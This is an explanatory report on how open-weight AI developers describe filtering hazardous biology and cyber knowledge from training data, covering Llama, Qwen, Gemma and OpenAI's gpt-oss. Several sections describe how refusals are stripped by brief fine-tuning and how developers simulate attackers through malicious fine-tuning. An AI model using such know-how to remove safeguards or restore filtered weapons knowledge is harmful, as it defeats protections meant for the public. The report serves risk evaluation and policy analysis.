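# Claims of hazardous-data filtering in open-weight AI model releases

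## What a filtering claim says, and why public weights change its importance

Hazard filtering means removing material that teaches a dangerous skill, such as growing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network, from the text used to train a language model. The aim is to prevent the model from learning the skill at all, rather than to have it learn the skill and then refuse to help. Some developers who publish their models say they have filtered in this way. OpenAI said so about its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 the question of whether training data had been filtered had also come up for releases from Meta and from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. Most developers do not say whether they filter. Those that do often give it a sentence or two in a model card, the document published with a model to describe its training, tests and limits.

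A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that store what it has learned. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, by sending requests to the company's servers, without access to the weights. A fully open model is an open-weight model whose developer also publishes the training data and code.

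More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that open weights make advanced AI more accessible and help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The companies conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed banning them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied days later that openness seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

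### The stages of training

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, teaches the model to predict text from a corpus of trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data that some papers call annealing. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it and has not been trained to refuse anything. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests but does not remove what it has learned. Developers also save intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from partway through training, and a few publish those too.

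*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from existing research that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that later attempts to remove it have mostly worked poorly. Filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data avoids this removal problem, but only if the developer also keeps the text out of later training stages. Mid-training often favours dense technical writing, and a few relevant papers there could restore some of what the pretraining filter took out.

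### Three purposes of filtering

Developers filter training data for several purposes, which their documents often combine under a phrase like "safe, high-quality data". Quality filtering removes duplicates, spam and broken web pages, because a model trained on cleaner text performs better. Filtering for privacy and offensive content removes personal details, pornography and abuse. Developers commonly block websites known for adult or toxic material, as Casper and colleagues note, but they follow no standard for doing so. Hazard filtering removes text from which a reader could learn to do something dangerous.

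A well-written journal article on how a virus gains the ability to spread between mammals would easily pass a quality filter, and a developer who weights the corpus towards good prose may even train the model on it several times. The second kind of filter would also keep the article because it contains no phone numbers or slurs, so only a filter for hazardous knowledge would remove it.

According to the evidence that Casper and colleagues review, filtering out whole areas of science or engineering can build a lasting safeguard into a model, but filtering out toxic language or examples of compliance with harmful requests does not. Filtering also did not work well for very narrow scientific topics. So a developer can truthfully report removing "harmful content" even if the filtering did not affect what the model could teach about weapons.

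### Which safeguards survive publication

When someone asks a closed model for help with a dangerous pathogen, the company may already have checked who the customer is. A classifier, a separate program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, can block the question before it reaches the model. If the question gets through, the model may refuse because it was trained to, and another classifier can block the answer if it doesn't. If these safeguards fail, staff who monitor usage can still find the account and ban it. Anthropic reported doing this in 2026 to users who had misused Claude, in a case that CBS News tied to possible biological weapons development. The company can also change or withdraw the model afterwards.

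Most of this no longer applies when a company publishes the weights. People who download the model run it on their own hardware, so the company can't see the requests or who is making them. It can publish its classifiers alongside the weights, but users can choose not to run them. The company also can't correct copies that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases on this point. OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models.

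Refusal training remains in the weights after release, and so does the absence of certain knowledge if the developer filtered the training data. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* distinguishes a model's capability, which limits the help it could give, from its guardrails, which govern how much of that help a user actually gets. Refusal training affects only the guardrails.

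How little then protects the first is something that Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, set out to measure. They took five models from Meta's Llama-3 family, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and recorded two quantities for each. One was accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that researchers use as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons; with four options per question, guessing yields about 25%. The other was compliance, the share of openly dangerous biology questions that the model answered. Their estimate of "effective dangerous capability" is the product:

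effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

A model's score is its accuracy multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it answers. The safety gap is the difference between its scores before and after someone removes its refusals. For example, a hypothetical model with 80% accuracy that answers 4% of dangerous requests scores about 0.03. If it answers 90% of them after the removal, it scores 0.72, although its knowledge of biology is unchanged.

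Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, but after further training on just 51 examples, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio hardly changed, ranging from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, with or without refusals. The gap between accuracy and initial compliance therefore widened with size. With refusals in place, nearly all the models scored below 0.05, so a developer who tested only the finished assistants would have judged the smallest and the largest about equally safe. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception, since it complied fairly often from the start. The extra training also made answers to harmless trivia questions rate 10 to 30 percentage points worse, but this loss shrank as the models grew.

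These results come from older models, which Meta released in 2024 with fairly ordinary safeguards. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family showed the same pattern, but two families are a small sample. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that their product could overstate the danger if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones in WMDP.

The basic finding appears to hold in more recent work. In October 2026 Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biology at the policy research organisation RAND, described a study in which her team tested several open-weight models. She said their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", within reach of many capable actors. She did not name the models or say how much the removal cost, so her account is better evidence for the direction of the earlier result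 than for the size of the effect.

Users also do not have to remove a model's refusals themselves. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. The group also scored models from 0 to 100 on how consistently they refuse requests related to terrorism. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, and a version without refusals scored about 3, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The benchmark measures whether a model provides what someone asked for, not whether that person could act on the answer.

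Missing knowledge is harder to restore than safeguards are to remove, because someone has to train it back in. Undoing a strict pretraining filter often takes significantly more computing power than undoing post-training safeguards, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), and developers have sometimes cited such filtering as a justification for releasing weights. A filtering claim matters more when weights are public because the filter may then be the only barrier that takes an attacker real effort to overcome, whereas a closed service has many others.

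How much effort it takes to restore filtered knowledge is less settled. According to Casper and colleagues, the best independently tested post-training defences withstand several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning, meaning further training by a user who wants to undo a safeguard. In EleutherAI's Deep Ignorance experiments, filtered models resisted thousands of steps. But thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, finding suitable training text would be the more serious obstacle, and nobody has established how serious it is. Without any further training, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can still answer questions about a document that a user provides or that it finds with a search tool.

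### Six questions for reading a claim

A claim of filtering can mean anything from blocking a list of websites to redesigning the whole corpus. Six questions help to tell which.

1. Which hazard? Developers often write of CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and sometimes of cyberattacks. A filter for one does nothing about another, and some are harder to build. The knowledge needed for attacking computers overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed for defending them, and Casper and colleagues treat the value of filtering there as an open question.

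2. Which training stages? A filter on pretraining data alone leaves mid-training and post-training as routes back in.

3. What method? A developer might block sources, search for keywords, train a classifier, or combine these. The details matter, since filtering has succeeded in some experiments and failed in others.

4. How much did the developer remove? A share of documents or tokens gives a reader some idea of the trade-off. A very small share may mean that the filter missed a lot, and a large one that it swept up ordinary biology. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit the amount, along with the computing power that the developer spent on filtering.

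5. What effect did anyone measure? The best evidence is a matched comparison, a test of two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. For open weights the test should also cover what happens after adversarial fine-tuning.

6. Can outsiders check? Published data would allow it, as would published filter code or an unfiltered twin of the model. With the weights alone, an outsider can find that a model scores badly on virology but cannot easily tell whether a filter caused this or the corpus was simply thin on virology.

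Good answers to the last two questions are rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation practices suited to open release. One family met all four, and most met none.

A developer might write in a model card: "We applied rigorous filtering to our pretraining corpus to remove low-quality text, personal information and harmful content, including CBRN material." "CBRN" identifies the hazard only broadly, since it covers four fields that need different filters, and the sentence doesn't mention cyberattacks. It covers pretraining but leaves open whether data from later stages was filtered. The developer calls the filtering "rigorous" but doesn't describe the method or state how much text was removed. A total for all three purposes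 would not help much, because nearly all of the removed text could be spam. The developer also reports no test of the filter's effect and provides nothing that an outsider could inspect. A reader can conclude that the developer claims to have removed some weapons-related text from the pretraining data. That is more than most model cards offer, but the filter could still have changed almost nothing.

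A developer may filter hazardous data without saying so, for commercial reasons or because describing the filter would help people get around it. When a model card doesn't mention hazard filtering, the accurate entry is therefore "no statement found in this document" rather than "no filtering".

### Limits of the argument

Nobody can recall model weights after a public release, so a filter also has to hold against tools developed later. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that frontier AI systems may help users restore capabilities that developers deliberately filtered out. A model's resistance to such recovery could look respectable at release and fall within a year or two, even if the model itself doesn't change.

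The argument can also overstate the importance of knowledge. Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then design, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. On this view, even a perfect filter would block only part of one step. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she adds that AI has luckily not yet crossed "most dangerous thresholds" in biology.

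Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments may create a false sense of security because they often treat tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people supposedly cannot learn from text, as a barrier. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case applies to biology only by analogy, but it counts against the assumption that written knowledge is never the bottleneck. If they are right, filtering is more useful than Guerra's "small step" suggests.

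Filtering is not sufficient under either position. RAND (2026) proposes nine layered measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, and safeguards for open models are only one part of them. Others include screening customers who buy biological precursors, early warning of outbreaks and real-time monitoring of how people use AI. Such monitoring can't cover a model running on someone's own computer, so the other measures matter more. Guerra expects that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state programme. Even a lone actor may have a choice of models, and one developer's filtering offers little protection if a comparable unfiltered model can be downloaded.

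## Open-weight releases before August 2025: what their documents said about filtering

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. It had excluded its own users' data from the training corpus, along with certain websites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states that, beyond this, "no additional filtering was conducted on the datasets". Over the next two years, Meta, Alibaba and Google described filters for pornography, child abuse material, duplicates and poor writing, but none of them mentioned a filter for weapons or hacking when describing their training data.

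### Llama 2 to Llama 4

Meta gave three reasons for not filtering toxic text out of Llama 2's training data: a model trained on hate speech is better at recognising it, aggressive filters can accidentally delete text about some demographic groups, and models trained on less filtered data needed fewer examples to learn safe behaviour later. A toxicity filter would also have removed very little, since a classifier flagged only about 0.2% of the English documents that Meta sampled.

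The first two reasons concern offensive language and don't apply to weapons. Deleting protocols for growing a pathogen would not make a model worse at spotting hate speech. The third reason might apply, if a model has to know something about pathogens to recognise a request it should refuse.

Meta filtered more for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes removing adult sites, sites with large amounts of personal data, and domains "ranked as harmful according to a variety of Meta safety standards". Meta also counted "dirty words" to catch adult sites missing from the block lists, and removed duplicates and low-quality pages. The paper does not define "harmful", so the blocked domains may have included some sites about weapons. But this kind of filter works on whole websites, and Meta had no obvious reason to block a scientific journal. It even built classifiers to find pages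 with mathematics, scientific reasoning and code. The text under the heading "Safety Pre-training" covers personal data and how often the model repeats its training text word for word, but does not mention weapons.

The training-data section of Meta's model card became much less detailed with Llama 4, released in April 2025. According to the copy in NVIDIA's *llama 4 scout 17b 16e instruct*, Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion. The data came from public and licensed sources and from Meta's own products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts. The section gives a cutoff date of August 2024 but lists no filters. Meta wrote in its announcement that it also used "specialized datasets" in mid-training, partly to help the model handle longer inputs.

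### "Safety" filters in Qwen, Gemma and InternLM2

Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) discusses mostly data quality. The Qwen team used an earlier Qwen model to score training documents and discard poor ones. It also cut the share of text from online shops, social media and entertainment, and raised the share from technology, science and academic research. The report's data section does not mention removing dangerous material from the added science text.

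The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (May 2025) describes something close to the tools needed for hazard filtering. The Qwen team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for educational value, field, domain and "safety", and used such labels to choose the training mix document by document. With labels like these, a developer could find and drop documents that are both about virology and unsafe. The report does not define "safety" or explain what, if anything, the team removed on that basis. The team also doubled the corpus to 36 trillion tokens, partly with text extracted from PDF documents, and added a training stage of about 5 trillion tokens weighted towards science, engineering and code.

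NVIDIA's *Gemma 3 model* reproduces Google's short list of what Google filtered for Gemma 3. The list covers child sexual abuse material, which Google filtered at several stages, "certain personal information and other sensitive data", and content that fell short of Google's policies on quality and safety. Google was already using this wording in March 2025. "Sensitive data" and "safety" could both include weapons, but the wording does not make this clear.

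Some developers described their methods in much more detail than most. InternLM2's developers blocked about 13 million domains and used a list of 36,289 unsafe words, according to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) on the Chinese open-weight model. They then ran one classifier for pornography and another for toxicity. However, the stated targets are toxic and pornographic text. The wider research field used "safety" in a similar way. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) gives harmful content and privacy violations as its examples of the risks in pretraining data.

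| Release | Document and date | Filters described | Filter for weapons or hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Touvron and colleagues, July 2023 | Some sites with much personal information | Meta stated that it did no additional filtering |
| Llama 3 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, July 2024 | Personal data, adult sites, "harmful" domains, duplicates, low quality | No statement found in the sections on pretraining data and safety pretraining |
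| Qwen2.5 | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, December 2024 | Low quality | No statement found in the data section |
| Gemma 3 | Google's model card, copy from NVIDIA, March 2025 | Child sexual abuse material, personal and "sensitive" data, quality, "safety" | No statement found in the list of filters |
| Llama 4 | Meta's model card, copy from NVIDIA, April 2025 | None in the training-data section | No statement found in the training-data section |
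| Qwen3 | *Qwen3 Technical Report*, May 2025 | Labels for educational value, field, domain and "safety" to support filtering | No statement found in the data section |

### Refusals, moderation models and licences

Developers put most of their safety work into post-training. For Llama 2, Meta recruited more than 350 people to try to elicit harmful answers from the model, and used what they found for further training. On the smallest model, the number of successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Some testers looked specifically at nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. "Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" called their findings "marginal" and said Meta had mitigated them, without giving details.

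On a standard test, the largest Llama 2 base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, and post-training reduced this to 0.01% in the chat version. A developer could reasonably conclude that toxicity is better handled by leaving the data alone and correcting the model's behaviour afterwards, since the behaviour is the harm. The same approach is harder to justify for weapons, because the knowledge itself is hazardous.

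Other developers followed a similar order. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), Qwen's developers annotated conversations about violence, bias and pornography to fine-tune the first Qwen model. For Qwen2.5, they made harmlessness one of the goals of reinforcement learning. Mistral seems to have done less. *TuCo* (2025), a paper on how fine-tuning shapes models' answers, lists safety data in the post-training of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, but describes the Mistral model it studied as fine-tuned only to follow instructions.

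With Llama 3, Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a separate moderation model that checks requests and answers against 13 hazard categories, including "Indiscriminate Weapons". It cut policy violations by 65% on average across Meta's tests. In English, checking both requests and answers cut violations by 86% but roughly doubled the refusal rate for harmless requests, which gives even honest users a reason to switch it off. Google offered its own classifier, ShieldGemma 2, for dangerous, sexually explicit and violent content, according to its *ShieldGemma model card*.

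The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (October 2025) describes how the Qwen team built a moderation model. The team needed examples of unsafe answers to train it on, but its assistant models rarely produced any, so it generated them with base models such as Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba had already published Qwen2.5-72B, so anyone else could have done the same.

Licences added little protection, since even a strict one would only deter people who care about complying with it. Meta released Llama 3 under its own community licence. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict how people use the model.

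### Meta's uplift tests for Llama 3

Meta's best evidence that Llama 3 was safe to release came from two tests of uplift, the risk that a new technology adds beyond that of existing tools such as web search.

In the test on chemical and biological weapons, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal scientific training, while others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3, which could search the web, run code, and draw on hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

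Each plan had to cover obtaining an agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored every stage on measures such as scientific accuracy, level of detail and the chance of avoiding detection. They used a Delphi process, a structured way of reconciling expert judgements, to reduce individual bias. Meta then combined the stage scores into one score per plan.

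Teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher than teams without it. This was true overall, for each model size (70 billion and 405 billion parameters), and for chemical and biological scenarios separately. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making chemical or biological attacks more likely.

A web-only control group is the right comparison for measuring added risk, and the search tools and library gave the model a fair chance to help. But there can still be a modest effect when a result isn't statistically significant. Meta's researchers reported an analysis showing that their sample was large enough, yet they described the result without giving the number of teams or the scores. They also did not state whether participants used a version of the model with its refusals removed, as a determined attacker would. The test measured only planning, since nobody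 did any laboratory work.

The cyberattack test involved 62 Meta volunteers, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. They attempted one hacking challenge using only the internet, then another of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither group improved significantly. Everyone did the unaided challenge first, so practice should, if anything, have made the model look more useful than it was. In a separate test, Meta let the models attack a vulnerable machine on their own. The models found open ports but never broke in, across 20 runs with the 70B model and 23 with the 405B model.

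### Why the approach seemed reasonable, and what changed

A developer in 2024 could have made a good case for leaving weapons-related science in the training data. Models could not yet do much with it, and an attacker could already find the relevant text on the web without a model's help. Meta's uplift tests supported both points. Filtering would also have had an immediate drawback, because crude methods such as keyword matching can remove a lot of useful text and developers wanted their models to be good at science.

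Experiments at the time gave some support to the worry that filtering would make models perform worse. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering a web corpus for toxicity made the model worse at most kinds of question answering. But filtering the same corpus for quality made it better at nearly everything, even though this removed more than 10% of the data. So the effect depended on which text a developer removed. Neither filter targeted hazardous knowledge, and EleutherAI did not publish its comparison of matched models trained with and without hazard filtering until August 2025.

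The claim that open models were weak fit Llama 2 but quickly became outdated. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic subjects, the largest Llama 2 model scored 68.9%, compared with GPT-4's 86.4%. Llama 3 405B reached 87.3% a year later, and Qwen3's largest base model reached 87.8% in 2025. A Qwen3 base model with 32 billion parameters, less than half the size of the largest Llama 2, scored 83.6%. The developers ran their own tests, so small differences mean little, but the overall rise is clear. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* said that open releases, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1, had substantially narrowed the gap with closed models.

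This also means that Meta's uplift result, which applied to Llama 3 with the tools of mid-2024, can't be assumed to hold for a stronger model or for the same model with better tools.

There is less reason to trust refusal training, because Dombrowski and colleagues removed most refusals from the same Llama-3 family with very little further training. The case for unfiltered data now depends on the claim that the knowledge itself adds little risk, which is harder to defend as models improve.

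Qwen's developers have put more scientific text into each generation of their models, and a model trained without virology would be less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers. Any hazard filter therefore has to separate a small amount of dangerous biology from a much larger amount that people want the model to learn.

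## OpenAI's gpt-oss: the stated CBRN filter and the worst-case test

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, named for their approximate size in billions of parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states in one sentence that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, its closed 2024 model. A later passage repeats that OpenAI removed "certain harmful data" related to CBRN. Even this brief statement was a change, because Meta, Alibaba and Google had not mentioned weapons when they described their filters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

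OpenAI also downsampled several biology-related datasets to about half their size, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of the larger model. This is cruder than hazard filtering because it removes biology text without singling out the dangerous parts, and a fact that appears in many papers would probably remain in the training data.

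### The filter from GPT-4o

For details of the reused filter, the model card refers readers to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes it in one bullet point. OpenAI used its Moderation API, a tool for flagging harmful text, and unspecified "safety classifiers" to remove data that could contribute to harmful content or "information hazards". The list of such material includes child sexual abuse material, hateful content and violence, and ends with CBRN. The safety classifiers presumably did most of the CBRN filtering, but OpenAI did not explain what content they flagged.

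In 2024, OpenAI wrote that most of the effective safety measures come after pretraining, because filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". It described filtering as an additional layer of defence. That was reasonable for a closed model, but with the open-weight gpt-oss, OpenAI lost most of its safeguards other than the filter.

GPT-4o's test results don't suggest that the filter removed much. The model scored 69% on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting related to biological threats. OpenAI later used what appears to be the same test on gpt-oss, and gave 63% as the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-4o's score counted the most common of ten answers to each question, which may have raised it, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the model would have scored without the filter.

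The six questions for reading a filtering claim give the following results for gpt-oss:

| Question | What OpenAI disclosed | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Which hazard? | CBRN, with an emphasis on biosecurity | How much the filter covered the other three fields. No statement found in the model card on filtering for cyberattacks |
| Which training stages? | Pretraining | Whether OpenAI also filtered the post-training data, which included science problems |
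| What method? | The Moderation API, safety classifiers, and downsampling of some biology data | What the classifiers counted as CBRN material and how often they made mistakes |
| How much did OpenAI remove? | About half of several biology datasets | Which datasets these were, and how much the CBRN filter removed |
| What effect did anyone measure? | A comparison with another OpenAI model, which concerns the downsampling | The effect of the CBRN filter |
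| Can outsiders check? | The weights are public | The data, the filter and any unfiltered version of the model are not |

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text according to a policy the user writes. OpenAI made them by fine-tuning the two gpt-oss models, so they share the same pretraining and any effect the filter had on it.

### How OpenAI simulated an attacker

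OpenAI based its case for release on a worst-case test rather than on the filter. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, then measured how capable it had become. Their method, which they called "malicious fine-tuning", is adversarial fine-tuning that the developer carries out before release, in the role of the attacker. They argued that other developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refuses unsafe requests.

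Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who has technical expertise and can collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing power, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They tested only gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models. They used a nearly finished version, so their figures differ slightly from those in the model card.

OpenAI first used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding the answers the trainer wants, to train the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version further on biology questions and web browsing, and another on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI did not release either version.

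Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They used four main biology tests.

| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | Below the baseline, one point above o3, similar to Kimi K2 |
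| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix published laboratory protocols that contain added errors | 54% | Below the baseline and o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline, below o3, no clear difference from the three open-weight models |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in 52 protocols that are not available online | 36.4% | Below the baseline and o3, above the three open-weight models |

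The Gryphon questions come closest to what an attacker would ask. The original gpt-oss scored zero on them because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it beat the experts. The model could search the web during the test, so its answers didn't have to come from pretraining.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. According to OpenAI, SecureBio still rated the model below o3 in reliability and depth in a wider assessment, which included people trying to draw out dangerous answers.

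The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model came within 3 percentage points of o3, but its gain over the original gpt-oss was small enough to be noise. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original model had never refused these tasks.

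### The release decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. It rates a model "High" in biology if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after the fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

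The original abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* states that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. The 2026 conference version instead states that the results led its authors to believe the net new harm was "limited".

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on the method beforehand. One of them, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, made 17 recommendations and considered six of them highly urgent. It later judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six and partly addressed the other, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them with METR or explain its reasoning.

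This gap matters because the conclusion depended heavily on ProtocolQA. As METR points out, it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 hadn't already beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI then added TroubleshootingBench, and both o3 and gpt-oss scored below the experts on it, which gives the conclusion some further support. But outsiders can't tell how close either model came to counting as High.

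METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI limited it to improvements feasible within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an earlier draft, but said its conclusions had not changed.

### What the results say about the filter

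None of the scores above isolates the effect of the CBRN filter. That would require comparing gpt-oss with an otherwise identical model trained without the filter, and OpenAI did not report training one.

The closest thing to a test of the filter's effect is a comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performs about as well on general science and mathematics. OpenAI had not downsampled o4-mini's biology data in the same way, so Wallace and colleagues expected it to do better on biology. They removed its refusals with the same training data they had used for gpt-oss and found that the two models performed similarly on biology too. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

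This negative result applies mainly to the downsampling, because Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini's data had also gone through the CBRN filter. If it had, the comparison could not show what the filter did. The models may also differ in size, data and training, any of which could hide a modest loss.

Wallace and colleagues also saw a possible benefit, since attackers might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology if halving the biology data made no visible difference. That seems plausible for the kind of text that OpenAI downsampled, because the training data still included plenty of it. It is less convincing for documents that the CBRN filter removed entirely. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that putting those documents back "could provide further gains over incremental RL", meaning the reinforcement learning they had used.

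OpenAI did not try this, so its worst-case test omits the attack most relevant to a hazard filter. Its gains in biology came mostly from removing refusals and adding web browsing, neither of which restores missing knowledge to the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), EleutherAI's study from the same month, did compare filtered and unfiltered models.

### Why the biology scores show no clear loss

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looked for signs of the filter in OpenAI's published scores. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, he writes that the model does not appear to have become substantially worse at any biology task. He had hoped OpenAI would filter virology text thoroughly enough to greatly lower the score on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, but saw no sign that it had. He guessed that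 the filter does very little, though he put the chance of a big effect at about 40%.

The simplest explanation is that the filter was weak. OpenAI had built it for GPT-4o, a closed model in which filtering was a minor safeguard, and GPT-4o still did well on biology questions. The classifiers may have caught openly threatening text but let through most of the scientific literature.

But a filter that worked as intended could also leave these scores unchanged if the model learned enough from ordinary science. OpenAI weighted the corpus towards science, technology and code. Much of what a virologist needs to fix a failed experiment is general laboratory technique, such as how to keep cells alive or avoid contaminating a sample, and a filter aimed at weapons would be unlikely to remove it. A model that reasons well can work out some of the rest. If this is what happened, a developer would have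 to remove much legitimate biology to lower the scores.

The tests might also miss what the filter removed. Wallace and colleagues describe most of them as harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps in making a weapon. A filter could have removed detailed accounts of past weapons programmes, for example, without making the model worse at fixing a common laboratory protocol. Web browsing could also hide a loss of knowledge. This explanation is weaker for virology, where one would expect a biosecurity filter to have some effect.

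"No clear loss" means no loss relative to other models. OpenAI may have filtered the data for o3 and o4-mini too, so the comparison may not reveal the filter's effect. One commenter on Greenblatt's post also argued that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss so heavily to benchmarks that it did much worse on unfamiliar or private tests, which Greenblatt found plausible. If so, the model could score well on biology benchmarks despite gaps in its knowledge.

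A weak filter and relearning from general science seem the most likely explanations, perhaps in combination, but the published evidence can't show how much each contributed. Even a rough figure for how much text the filter removed would help. In another reply, someone who studies data filtering pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how much data it removed, how much effort this took or how sophisticated the method was. They expected that a company could share far more without giving away trade secrets. They also had not known that OpenAI filtered GPT-4o's data, although OpenAI had mentioned it in the system card a year earlier. Outsiders could learn a little more by testing the model before post-training, but OpenAI did not release a base model.

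### Testing the worst case instead of relying on the filter

OpenAI's approach has a clear advantage over a filtering claim alone. If a skilled and well-funded attacker can't make the model dangerous enough to matter, the developer can release it safely whether or not the filter worked. The developer also doesn't have to prove that its safeguards will last, because the test assumes attackers will remove them.

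The argument depends on the strength of the simulated attack, though. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple, so others might draw more capability out of the model. METR notes that OpenAI's scenario also excluded actors with greater resources. A biology start-up, for example, might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights. An attacker could then use those weights to get the filtered knowledge without doing the retraining.

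The comparison with other open-weight models goes out of date even faster. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the process. OpenAI tested them and concluded that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, so releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The new models strengthened the case for release within weeks without making gpt-oss any safer.

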